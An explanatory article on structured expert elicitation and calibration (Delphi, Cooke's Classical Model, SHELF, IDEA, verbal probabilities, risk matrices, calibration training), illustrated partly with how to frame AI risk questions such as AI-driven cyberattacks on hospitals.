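# Calibration of structured expert elicitation, and its use for judging AI risk indicators and safeguards

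## What expert elicitation is and what it means to be calibrated

Structured expert elicitation is a documented procedure for asking specialists for probabilities, or for ranges of a quantity, and combining their answers. Analysts use it when a decision depends on a number that no data set contains. Regulators have used it for reactor accidents, volcanologists for eruptions and health agencies for food-borne disease. People who assess AI systems also lack such data. A test can show that a model answers hard questions in virology, but not how much more likely that makes an attack.

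One such decision is whether to restrict oceangoing ships in the North American Great Lakes. The ships enter through the St. Lawrence Seaway and have brought invasive species with them. The decision depends partly on what the damage costs. Estimating that cost means comparing the lakes as they are with how they would be if the seaway had never opened, and nobody can measure the latter. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe how Rothlisberger and colleagues asked nine specialists to estimate the losses. The specialists' combined estimate for sportfishing was a median loss of $106 million a year, with a 5% chance that the loss exceeded $800 million.

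Telephoning just one of the nine experts would have been cheaper, but that one could have been the best calibrated or the worst. All nine were well qualified, yet they did very differently on thirteen questions whose answers later came out in government reports, such as the weight of fish landed commercially in 2006. Each expert's score was the probability of a mismatch at least as bad as the one observed between their stated ranges and the true answers, if those ranges were right. The best expert scored 0.45 and the worst about one in a billion.

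*Improving the Reliability of Judgements* (2022), a chapter on decisions in conservation, reports that studies repeatedly find no correlation between experts' performance under uncertainty and attributes such as years of experience, age or peer recommendation. Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 elicitations from 2006 to March 2015 and found that only 87 of 320 experts had calibration scores above 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a statistical hypothesis. About a third scored below 0.0001. Most of the 320 experts had answered only about ten test questions, which made the 0.05 threshold easier to pass.

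### Which questions suit it

Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, call a procedure structured only if it meets five requirements. Its questions must have a clear operational meaning, and its rules must be open to review. It must also anticipate the main psychological and motivational biases, leave a thorough record, and give some opportunity to check the answers against facts. A committee that talks until it agrees on "moderate risk" fails most of these requirements.

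Expert elicitation suits only some questions. Colson and Cooke note that a panel is unnecessary for the speed of light, which is already known, and no help on the behaviour of a god, where nobody has relevant expertise. Their example of an ideal target is how poisonous a new substance is to people. An experiment could settle that in principle, though nobody would run it, and experts can reason from related measurements in other organisms. They also pass on a warning from Granger Morgan, an engineer who has written widely on the method, that predictive expertise may not exist where an outcome depends heavily on human behaviour. This applies to AI misuse, which depends partly on what an attacker would choose to do. Morgan's *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* adds that elicitation is not a cheap alternative to doing the science.

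### Probabilities and ranges

Experts supply subjective probabilities, which are numbers between 0 and 1 (or percentages) for how strongly a person believes that something is true or will happen. Psychologists doubt that such a number already exists in the expert's head before anyone asks for it, and *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* also holds that the procedure partly shapes the belief. An analyst can compare a stated probability with what turns out to be true, but can't check whether it matches the "real" one in the expert's head, because asking is the only way to learn what the expert believes.

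Elicitation questions ask about either an event or a quantity. Hanea and colleagues used event questions, for example whether the Turkish government would release the imprisoned Kurdish leader Abdullah Ocalan before 1 April 2013. The expert answers with one probability. For a quantity, such as tonnes of fish, the expert gives a range. This typically consists of a value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a value that the truth has a 95% chance of falling below. The outer values are the ends of a 90% credible interval.

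People often put a range around the probability of an event, such as "between 10% and 30%". Such a range is hard to interpret for a one-off event, because the event either happens or doesn't, and no observation could show that the probability lay outside the bounds. Hanea and colleagues still ask for these bounds, mainly because stating them makes people think harder about their best estimate, but they mostly score the best estimate. For quantities, *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* warns of a different mistake, in which experts report how much individual cases vary when asked how uncertain they are. For example, a doctor asked for a range for the average recovery time might give the quickest and slowest recoveries on the ward, even though thirty years of practice have left little doubt about the average.

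### Calibration, informativeness and consistency

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Of the events to which a person gives 70%, about 70% should happen, and of that person's 90% intervals, about 90% should contain the true value. It is a property of a batch of judgements. A single forecast of 70% is neither calibrated nor uncalibrated, whatever happens next. (Colson and Cooke prefer the term "statistical accuracy", because "calibration" suggests that the analyst adjusts the experts as one would adjust an instrument.)

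Good calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. Suppose a company ships 100 software releases in a year and 30 of them have a serious flaw. Ann knows the base rate, which is the overall frequency of flaws, and gives every release a 30% chance of being flawed. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help her manager decide which releases to hold back. Ben gives 90% to 20 releases, of which 18 are flawed, and 15% to the other 80, of which 12 are flawed. He is as well calibrated as Ann, and the manager can use his forecasts to make that decision. Carol says 30 releases are certainly flawed and 70 are certainly sound. Her forecasts are as decisive as possible, but she is poorly calibrated, because only 20 of the 30 are flawed and 10 of the 70 are flawed as well.

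Informativeness is how narrow or decisive a judgement is, whether or not it is right. Ann has too little of it and Carol too much. When people give ranges, informativeness conflicts with calibration, since anyone can include the true value by making the range wide enough. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, give the example of a house that sells for $500,000. An estimate of $480,000 to $520,000 and one of $200,000 to $800,000 both contain the price, but only the narrower one helps a person decide what to bid. If the house had sold for $525,000, many people would still have preferred the narrow estimate, even though it missed the price.

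Consistency can mean three things. The first is whether a person's judgements obey the rules of probability. The chance that a treated animal dies and the chance that it survives must add up to 100%, yet experts give different estimates of a conservation action's effect depending on whether the question mentions mortality or survival. People also rate a detailed story as more likely than the general event that includes it, which it cannot be. The second is whether the same person gives the same answer when asked again with no new evidence. The third is whether different raters agree when given the same evidence. All three are easier to test than calibration because they can be tested without knowing the outcome. For the same reason, they can't replace a test of calibration, since raters can agree with each other and all be wrong.

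### Overconfidence

Most people start out giving ranges that are too narrow. Summarising earlier experiments, McKenzie and colleagues report that 90% intervals typically contain the true value between 30% and 60% of the time. Moore and Healy, in *Trouble With Overconfidence*, call this overprecision, to distinguish it from other kinds of overconfidence, such as overrating one's own performance. Soll, Palley and colleagues, in *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, suggest this is partly because people are aware that they lack knowledge but do not know how to express this as a probability distribution of the right width.

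Experts can be nearly as overconfident as novices. McKenzie and colleagues asked 43 information technology professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, for 90% intervals on 20 questions about the IT industry and 20 about the university. Each group was expert on one set and novice on the other, so differences between the groups in age or education could not be mistaken for an effect of expertise. On questions that asked for a percentage, the experts' intervals contained the truth 44% of the time and the novices' 41%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experts' intervals were closer to the true values but also narrower, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. On questions that asked for quantities, the experts did somewhat better, at 43% against 36%. Another group of students, asked to guess the results for the percentage questions, expected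 the experts to be right about 75% of the time, and people who commission expert opinions probably overestimate experts in a similar way.

The experts in that experiment were answering trivia about their own field. Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast*, studied something closer to a real elicitation. In April 2020 they asked 140 British epidemiologists, statisticians, modellers and clinicians to predict four figures for the COVID-19 pandemic by the end of the year, each with a range that had a 75% chance of containing the answer. The ranges contained it 36%, 40%, 42% and 57% of the time. The median expert expected 30,000 deaths in the United Kingdom, and the official count was 75,346. Ranges given by members of the public contained the answer only 8% to 20% of the time, so expertise did improve calibration here, though it still fell well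 short of 75%. The experts were volunteers recruited through social media and all four questions concerned one pandemic, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

Weather forecasters are an exception. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* describes their predictions as strikingly accurate and attributes this to a reasonably predictable task with constant feedback. McKenzie and colleagues mention another exception, auditors whose 98% intervals on account balances were right 93% of the time after detailed training in stating probabilities. Feedback is not always enough, though. The Irish Times, in *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024), reports an analysis of 16,559 economic forecasts from experienced people who regularly learned how they had done. They were 53% confident on average and right 23% of the time, and when they were 100% confident they were right about two times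 in three, the same as Carol. Liberty Street Economics, the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports a more favourable result from the same long-running survey. It compares forecasters' stated uncertainty with the size of their errors and finds that the two match on average for forecasts up to a year ahead, but not beyond. AI risk questions tend to be poorly suited to good calibration because they have long horizons, few repetitions and hardly any feedback.

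### Where the protocols came from

The oldest of the formal procedures is Delphi, which Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey developed in the early Cold War at the RAND Corporation, an American military research institute. In the first exercise, described in heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, seven experts, four of them economists, estimated how many Hiroshima-type bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After further rounds of questionnaires, the range was 167 to 360. The work stayed secret for about ten years, until *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) described it publicly. The experts' opinions had converged considerably, but nobody ever found out whether the final range was right.

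The next advances came from nuclear safety. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study of reactor accidents that documented how expert judgements were obtained and opened the process to scientific review. According to Colson and Cooke, this exposed large differences between experts and raised the question of how to validate and combine their judgements. NUREG-1150, the commission's study of severe accidents at five American plants, was completed in 1990 and made formal expert panels a central part of the analysis. By then Roger Cooke and colleagues had proposed scoring experts against known answers. Four families of protocol are now in common use. They differ mainly in whether the experts talk to one another, whether they face test questions (questions whose answers the analyst knows or soon will), and how their answers are combined into one.

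In the **Delphi** method, experts do not debate face to face, but they may send in written reasons for their answers. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) gives the method's basic features as anonymous opinions, controlled feedback between rounds, and a statistical summary as the group's answer, usually the mean or median of the last round. Delphi does not use test questions. Opinions usually converge over the rounds, but they may converge on a wrong answer.

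Cooke's **Classical Model** uses test questions to weight experts' judgments. Each expert gives ranges for the quantities of interest and for a set of questions from the same field with checkable answers. The analyst then averages the experts' distributions using these weights, giving no weight to experts whose statistical accuracy on the test questions falls below a cutoff. Experts usually interact only during briefing and training, because discussion might make their errors more alike. An overview from Harvard School of Public Health (2019) lists cases where the model has been used, including the long eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat.

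**SHELF**, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, combines expert judgements mainly through discussion. The experts first make private judgements, then discuss them with a facilitator and agree on one distribution. They need not all believe it themselves, because the facilitator asks what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. SHELF has no scored test questions and no formula for weights, so the result depends heavily on the facilitator, and an outsider cannot easily reconstruct how the group combined its judgements into one distribution.

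The **IDEA protocol** (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) combines elements of the other families. Experts research the question and answer privately, see one another's answers, discuss the differences with a facilitator, and then revise in private. The analyst averages the revised answers, normally with equal weights, so the experts don't have to agree. Test questions are optional, but some recent users have added them to weight the experts as the Classical Model does. Hanea and colleagues refined the protocol in a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community started in 2011. Most of the tournament's questions resolved within a year, which gave the researchers a large set of outcomes that most elicitations never get.

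### Testing on other questions

Analysts use expert elicitation for questions without data, so, as Colson and Cooke note, they can rarely compare the experts' judgements with the true values of the variables of interest. They can instead measure calibration on similar questions and apply the result to the target questions. In the Great Lakes study, the two sets of questions were close. Experts predicted fish landings and angling days for 2006, and the target questions concerned the same quantities in 2025 and in a world without the seaway. Even so, an expert who is good at predicting next year's fish landings might be poor at imagining the lakes without invasive species, and scores on the thirteen test questions could not reveal this.

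Test questions are a better guide to an expert's calibration when they resemble the questions the panel must answer. Early work by Cooke, Mendel and Thijs found that performance on almanac questions, such as the population of Venice, does not predict performance on questions in an expert's own field. In AI, it is harder to find similar questions whose answers can be checked. A panel can check its prediction of next month's benchmark score, but it can't easily check a judgment that a safeguard would halve the chance of a serious attack. If the developer installs the safeguard and no attack follows, the panel has learned almost nothing about whether "half" was right.

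## Defining the question: explicit criteria, rating scales, worked examples and practice

Many questions about risk cannot be checked because their wording leaves open what would count as a yes. Clearer wording can fix this, although it does not help when the outcome never comes to light. A well-specified question states the event, the population it concerns, the time window, the conditions the expert should assume, and the rule for deciding afterwards whether the event happened.

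*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) gives an example from the American intelligence community's tournament, in which forecasters judged whether Silvio Berlusconi would resign, lose an election or a confidence vote, or otherwise leave office before 1 January 2012. The question listed the ways of leaving office, so nobody could argue later about whether a lost confidence vote counted.

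The 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, called a "large abrupt transition" in a major system of ocean currents very unlikely this century. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) point out in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* that two readers could disagree about that sentence because they understand "very unlikely" differently or because they have different changes in mind. An analyst who sees only the numbers the two readers give can't tell which reason explains the disagreement.

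Vague wording also lets experts' values influence their answers to factual questions, because a rating of "high" or "low" isn't false if nobody has defined the terms. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* gives the example of environmental experts who rate a risk high to be on the safe side, or low to avoid holding up a development.

### Rewriting a vague question

Suppose a government department asks a panel, "How likely is it that AI will lead to a serious cyberattack on hospitals?" Every expert can answer, but they will interpret the question differently.

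The analyst first has to define the event, because "serious" could mean leaked patient records, cancelled operations or deaths. The department is mostly worried about emergency care, so the analyst writes "a cyberattack that forces a hospital to turn ambulances away for at least 24 hours".

The question also has to specify the population, which for this American department is American hospitals. There are thousands of them, so if a single case were enough, most of the panel might answer close to 100% and the department would learn very little. The analyst therefore raises the threshold to five hospitals.

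The phrase "AI will lead to" is harder to define. It could include an attack in which someone used a chatbot to correct the spelling in an email. The analyst therefore counts only attacks in which an AI agent carried out the break-in without a person directing each step.

The analyst sets the time window to the calendar year 2027. Without a stated window, an expert thinking about next year might say 5% and one thinking about the next decade might say 60%, even if they agree completely.

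The experts may also differ about politics. Someone who expects Congress to restrict access to AI models will give a lower number than someone who doesn't, even if they agree about hospitals and hackers. So the question states what to assume. The research group MIT FutureTech did this in a survey on AI risks for 2025 to 2030, telling experts to assume that nobody would add further AI-specific protections.

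Last comes the rule for resolving the question. Hospitals and investigators often keep quiet about how attackers got in, so the rule has to say what silence means. The result is much longer than the original:

> Assume that no new US law restricts access to AI models before the end of 2027. What is the probability that, between 1 January and 31 December 2027, cyberattacks in which an AI agent carried out the break-in force at least five US hospitals to turn ambulances away for 24 hours or longer? The answer is yes if FBI reports published by 30 June 2028 identify at least five such hospitals, and no otherwise. If a law of this kind passes, the question is void.

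This question is narrower than the department's worry. An expert who thinks that such attacks will happen but stay secret should give it a low probability. The analyst can add a companion question about all attacks that occur, published or not. That question would be more relevant to the decision, but its answer might never be known. Neither question covers whether the attacks would have happened without AI, which nobody will be able to observe.

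Even a clear question needs testing, because people can misread it. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, asked 37 people which of two cities was farther from a third. Two of them apparently picked the nearer city every time. One of the two got 8% of these questions right, when guessing would have given about 50%. The researchers noticed the mistake because they had the answers. A forecast about 2027 can't be checked yet, so the same mistake would look like an unusual opinion. It is therefore worth asking a few experts to restate each question in their own words before the panel meets.

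A question's wording can also bias the answer. One remedy is to ask for both the chance that an event happens and the chance that it doesn't. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* cites an experiment by Williams and Mandel in which this made probability judgements more accurate and more coherent.

### Words and numbers

Experts often prefer to answer in words such as "unlikely". Organisations that use these words usually publish a table defining them. In the IPCC's table, "very likely" means a probability above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%.

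Budescu, Broomell and Por tested whether readers understand the words this way. They gave 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and asked what probability each was meant to convey. Some volunteers saw only the words, some could also open the IPCC's table, and others saw a numerical range beside each word. The share of best estimates that fell outside the IPCC's range was 53% without numbers in the text and 41% with them. A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. The median reading of "very unlikely" was 33% without numbers and 17% with them, so many readers who saw the range still gave estimates above its 10% limit.

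Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, describes a repeat of the Illinois study in 25 samples and 17 languages, with almost 11,000 responses. The public in every sample again read the statements as closer to 50% than the authors intended. Budescu attributes this partly to the table, because its ranges overlap (anything "very likely" is also "likely") and its outer categories are more extreme than ordinary usage. When the researchers redrew the boundaries to match how Americans use the words, the share of British and Australian readings that fitted the table rose from 26% to about 40%.

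Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, used the American intelligence community's table, whose ranges do not overlap. They randomly assigned 924 members of the public to one of four versions of the same eight sentences from intelligence reports. Each person gave a lowest, best and highest estimate of what the writers meant. The main measure was how far the range from lowest to highest overlapped with the official one. For example, if a reader answers 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53%.

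| What the reader saw | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Words, with a link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Words, with the range in a pop-up | 40% | 65% |
| Words, with the range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Fewer than half of the people with a link ever clicked on it, so a glossary in an appendix is a poor substitute for a number in the sentence. People also agreed less on the meaning of negative words than positive ones. The standard deviation of their best estimates was about 21 percentage points for "unlikely" and 13 for "likely".

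Describing probabilities in words causes the most misunderstanding when the probabilities are small, as many estimates of catastrophe are. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a systematic review, found that people put "rare" at 10% on average across the studies it pooled. If an expert calls a disaster "rare" and means one in ten thousand, a reader could take it to mean one in ten.

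Giving a numerical range partly answers the usual objection to replacing words with numbers, which is that a number makes thin evidence look solid. In the Illinois experiment, volunteers who saw narrower ranges gave narrower interpretations, so readers do notice how much precision a writer claims. People also get used to numbers. Wintle and colleagues mention a Canadian intelligence unit that put numbers beside its words from 2004 to 2011. Its analysts resisted at first, but later accepted the practice and paid more attention to the judgements behind the numbers.

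These experiments changed only how the probability appeared on the page, so they cleanly test that one component. They measured whether readers, most of whom were not experts, understood what the writer meant. They did not measure whether experts who answer in numbers are better calibrated. A more basic reason to collect numbers from a panel is that an analyst can't score the word "unlikely" against outcomes until somebody decides what it means. Frequencies such as "3 in 100" may also help. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* reports that people make fewer reasoning errors with them than with probabilities such as 0.03.

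### Rating scales and risk matrices

Many risk assessments ask for a rating on an ordinal scale, such as 1 to 5, instead of a probability. An ordinal scale ranks things without measuring how far apart they are. A risk matrix combines two such ratings, likelihood and severity, and assigns each combination a priority such as low, medium or high. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, noted that matrices were popular in fields from terrorism risk analysis to highway construction, although little research had rigorously tested whether they improve decisions.

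An example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a matrix rates a yearly chance below 10% as low and one from 10% to 50% as medium, and rates a loss of $1 million to $10 million as medium. A hazard with two medium ratings gets medium priority, and one with a low and a medium rating gets low priority. The expected loss is the chance multiplied by the size of the loss.

| Hazard | Chance per year | Loss if it happens | Expected loss per year | Priority |
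|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | $2 million | $240,000 | Medium |
| B | 8% | $9 million | $720,000 | Low |
| C | 40% | $9 million | $3,600,000 | Medium |

Hazard B has three times the expected loss of A but a lower priority. A and C have the same priority, although C's expected loss is fifteen times as large. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) describes a case from Cox in which a matrix from a US military standard puts two environmental hazards in the wrong order in the same way.

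Cox showed that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Matrices perform worst when rarer hazards are more harmful, and a manager who follows one can then do worse than by choosing at random. AI risks tend to have this pattern, ranging from frequent small frauds to very rare catastrophes.

Some organisations multiply the two ratings, so a likelihood of 2 and a severity of 5 give a score of 10. The scale doesn't justify this, because nobody has established that a 4 is twice as bad as a 2.

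One common fix is to anchor each level to something observable. For example, "severity 3" becomes "1 to 99 deaths", and "likely" becomes "more than once a year". Raters then mean the same thing by each level, and someone can later check whether they were right. The bracketed ranges that Wintle and colleagues tested anchor probability words in this way, but their result does not extend to severity levels.

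Anchoring does not make a scale's levels any finer. The second-highest level on MIT FutureTech's severity scale runs from mass casualties to a million deaths, so a safeguard that cut a death toll from 900,000 to 1,000 would not change the rating. However, the group asked its experts to spread 100 points over the five levels instead of choosing one, which at least shows how uncertain they were.

Talbot (2018), a consultant, defends risk matrices on the grounds that they keep a workshop on track and present complex data at a glance. A panel can have those benefits without the faults if it gives its estimates as probabilities and quantities and the analyst then draws the matrix for display.

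### Practice with feedback

Practice is the most direct way to reduce overconfidence, which a well-written question does not address. People answer questions with known answers, state how sure they are, and then see how often they were right at each level of confidence. Someone who learns that their "80% sure" answers are right 65% of the time can start saying 65% when they feel that sure.

In the classic experiments, reported in *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave one group 11 sessions of 200 questions each, with detailed feedback after every session. People improved considerably, and almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second group had only three sessions and showed the same pattern. About a third of the participants seemed to use probabilities well on some tasks before any training. The training consisted mainly of practice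 and feedback, so these experiments come close to testing the effect of those two alone.

In a follow-up, which included the questions about distances between cities, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tested whether people who study overconfidence can avoid it themselves. They gave 500 general-knowledge questions to 8 researchers who studied probability judgement, themselves included. They gave the same questions to 12 untrained people and to 15 people who had finished the training between three months and a year earlier. The calibration score was the average squared gap between stated probabilities and the share of correct answers, so lower was better. The trained group scored 0.0055, the researchers 0.0100 and the untrained group 0.0118. When untrained people said they were certain, they were right 85% of the time, against 96% for trained people. All 8 researchers were underconfident because they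 had overcorrected for the bias they studied.

The trained group's advantage may be partly luck, as Lichtenstein and Fischhoff warned. Most people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, and this test was about as hard as the training. Training did not make people better at telling hard questions from easy ones. When accuracy rose by 10 percentage points between the hard and the easy questions, average confidence rose by about 3 points among trained people and about 4 among untrained people. Trained people seem to have learned how confident to be on average for questions of a certain difficulty.

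A more recent study of professionals supports the same conclusion. Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a commercial online course of three to four hours. The course combined feedback with techniques for finding the right level of confidence. In one technique, the trainee chooses whether to win $1,000 if their answer is correct or to spin a wheel for the same prize, with odds equal to their stated confidence. A trainee who prefers the wheel is less sure than they said and should lower the number.

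Before the course, the analysts' 90% ranges for the populations of large cities were much too narrow. Afterwards, their calibration on this task improved by about one standard deviation (d = 1.05). On true-or-false questions about the same kind of facts, the analysts were underconfident before the course and more underconfident after it (d = 0.37). Analysts who improved more on one task did not tend to improve more on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made people less confident in general without teaching them to judge when they were right. The study had no untrained comparison group, and it can't show whether the effects last because most analysts took the second test within five days of finishing the course.

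Encouraging a whole panel to be less confident is probably still worthwhile when its experts will give ranges, because ranges are so often too narrow. When they will give yes-or-no probabilities, the organisers should first find out whether they tend to be overconfident or underconfident.

It is doubtful that practice on general-knowledge questions carries over to an expert's own field. In the original experiments, training transferred modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. Kelly and Mandel found no link between gains on two tasks that both concerned city populations, though these tasks were much more alike than general knowledge and biosecurity are. Neither team tested professionals on open questions from their own work. Performance on almanac questions also fails to predict performance in an expert's field, so it is safer to practise on questions from that field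 with recent answers. For AI, these could include last quarter's benchmark results or the number of incidents that a regulator reported last year.

The type of feedback also matters. Stone and Opel (2000) tested feedback about people's own performance separately from information about the experiment's subject, art. Kelly and Mandel list this among several experiments in which performance feedback improved calibration.

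### Brief training in forecasting tournaments

The Good Judgment Project, the research team that won the intelligence community's tournament, tested the effect of training on real forecasts. Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to no training or to about 45 minutes of instruction at the start of the season. One version taught probability, telling people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, and watch for errors such as overconfidence. Another version, which taught people to imagine different scenarios, helped less.

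They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1. Their version adds the errors for "yes" and "no", so it runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2, and someone who always answers 50% to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. In the first year, untrained people working alone scored 0.44 in the first week after a question opened, and those with probability training scored 0.40. In the last week before it closed, the scores were 0.31 and 0.29. In the second year, the gaps were similar for people working alone. Trained teams that year did better than untrained teams in the middle of the period a question was open (0.28 against 0.32), slightly worse in the first week, and the same in the last.

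Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, followed the training over all four years of the project. The training never took more than an hour, and it improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% compared with no training. The gain was small but lasted through seasons of roughly nine months. Forecasters could reread the material, so this is not evidence that they remembered the lesson for that long.

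The lessons on base rates, averaging, updating and bias were taught together, so we can't tell from these results which of them worked. Chang and colleagues call for research to separate their effects. The tournaments also didn't test the effect of feedback, because all participants could see their own scores, whether or not they had training. The experiment therefore measured what instruction adds when people already get feedback.

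Researchers also disagree about what the training changed. *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* reanalyses the tournament's first two years with a statistical model that separates forecasting ability from other influences on the scores. After controlling for those influences, the effect of training on ability mostly shrank or disappeared, and in some cases it reversed. Mellers and colleagues had already controlled for how early and how often people forecast, and still found an effect of training. The trained groups did score better, but perhaps partly because of how they approached the tournament, where people chose their own questions and revised their answers for months. Experts on a two-day panel can do neither, so training might benefit them less. The forecasters were also mostly well-educated generalists, and their questions stayed open for about 100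 days on average, whereas judgements about AI risk often concern much longer periods.

### Worked examples

A worked example shows the expert a question, the reasoning and an answer before the real questions begin. It can teach the format, and how to move from a base rate to an estimate, much faster than written instructions. It involves no practice or feedback, so the results of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff are not evidence that it works. The tournament training provides little evidence either, because its lessons were all tested together.

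The answer in a worked example can anchor experts' own estimates. People tend to start from a number they have just seen and adjust it too little, even when the number is irrelevant. If the hospital question follows a worked example that ends at 20%, some experts will probably start near 20%.

After their main experiment, Wintle and colleagues asked people what various probability words meant to them personally. Reassuringly, those who had seen the official ranges gave much the same answers as those who had not. But those ranges only defined words, and a worked example that gives the answer to a similar question is a more tempting starting point for an estimate. Kelly and Mandel suspect that slanted examples were part of the problem in the commercial course, which illustrated overconfidence far more often than underconfidence.

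One remedy is to give several examples with answers spread over the scale, say 2%, 45% and 90%, so that no single number stands out. For very rare events, the examples need to include much lower answers, because a set whose lowest answer is 2% might suggest to the panel that one in ten thousand is not a sensible answer.

Another option is to take the example from a different domain. To prepare experts for the hospital question, the analyst could show how to estimate the chance that a river floods a town next year. The river has flooded the town in 4 of the past 50 years, which gives 8%, and a new flood wall brings the estimate down to 3%. Experts see how to start from a frequency and adjust it, and are less likely to treat 3% as a hint about hospitals. However, they don't learn from this example where to find base rates for cyberattacks.

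Both remedies follow from what psychologists know about anchoring, but none of these experiments compared them with a single example from the same field. A large panel could test the effect of an example by randomly giving half of its experts a low-valued one and the other half a high-valued one. If the two halves then answer the real questions differently, the example is influencing their estimates.

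## Collecting the estimates: ranges, rounds, discussion and time

Organisers must decide whether the experts will answer alone or together, how many times they will answer, and how long they will get. Under the IDEA protocol, experts answer alone, talk with each other, and then answer alone again. Researchers have checked the resulting estimates against conditions on a coral reef, events in world politics and attempts to repeat published experiments. These tests supported some parts of the procedure much better than others.

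### An IDEA session, step by step

*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues) recommends a panel of about 10 to 20 people who differ in age, background and specialism. The main requirement is that they understand the questions.

The session starts with a briefing, in person or by conference call. The organisers explain why nobody can simply look up the answers, and go through the questions to make sure the wording is clear. They also ask the experts not to discuss the questions with one another yet, though experts may talk to anyone outside the panel and use any source.

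Each expert then researches the questions and answers them privately, giving reasons. Hemming and colleagues advise holding back background data, such as past figures, until after this round, so that the experts don't all start from the same number. The drawback is that an expert who fails to find a good base rate will do badly at first, though they can correct their answers later.

The analyst checks the answers for slips, such as a lowest value entered as the best guess, or a weight given in tonnes instead of kilograms. The experts then receive a chart of the whole panel's answers to each question, with codenames instead of names, along with the average and everyone's comments. Hanea and colleagues cite research on Delphi panels suggesting that people improve their estimates between rounds when they see the reasoning behind other people's numbers.

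In the discussion that follows, the facilitator picks out contrasting answers and asks what could make the true value high or low. The experts compare evidence without trying to reach agreement, and they often discover that they have read the question differently.

Suppose one expert put the chance of the hospital attacks in 2027 at 2% and another at 40%. They may find that the first was thinking about how rarely investigators publish such details, while the second had overlooked the rule that FBI reports must identify the hospitals. The second expert might lower their estimate to 10%, while the first has no reason to change theirs.

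After the discussion, each expert answers again in private, so they can change their minds, or refuse to, without anyone watching. IDEA still offers less anonymity than a traditional Delphi, because people can give away which estimate is theirs during the discussion. The analyst averages the second answers and sends the result to the panel for a last check.

### Three questions or four

For the probability of an event, the organisers ask experts how low it could realistically be, how high it could realistically be, and what their best guess is. The word "realistically" discourages experts from giving a range of 0% to 100%, which can't be wrong but provides no information.

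For a quantity, the organisers ask the same three questions and add a fourth, which is how sure the expert is that the true value lies between their lowest and highest estimates. The answer normally has to be between 50% and 100%, because someone who is only 30% sure thinks the truth probably lies outside the range, and experts rarely mean that. The organisers leave out the fourth question when they ask for the probability of a single event, because the answer would be a probability about a probability.

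The organisers ask the fourth question, rather than just asking for an 80% range, because people seem to be better at judging their confidence in a range they have already given than at giving a range for a set level of confidence. The analyst later converts all the ranges to the same level, usually 80% or 90%. Speirs‐Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, tested this difference in judgement on specialists in three studies. In the first two, 21 and 24 epidemiologists and public health experts predicted rates of infectious disease. In the third, 34 ecologists and biologists predicted populations of marine invertebrates.

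The second and third studies suggest that the four questions reduce overconfidence more than a format in which the researchers set the level of confidence and the experts give only a lowest, highest and best value. The difference was about 0.6 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 1.18), so the true benefit could be anything from negligible to very large.

Across all three studies, the experts' 80% ranges contained the true value 68.1% of the time, so the experts were still overconfident by about 12 percentage points. Speirs‐Bridge and colleagues call this a substantial decrease in overconfidence compared with previous studies. The result is better than the 30% to 60% that earlier researchers typically found for 90% ranges, though those researchers asked different people different questions.

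Other experiments support letting people choose their own level of confidence. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment by Teigen and Jørgensen in which people who chose their own level were less overconfident than people who had to give a range at a set level, such as 90%. It also cites Budescu and Du's finding that people's 90% ranges were too narrow, their 70% ranges about right and their 50% ranges too wide. An organiser who insists on a fixed level might therefore do better with 70% than with 90%.

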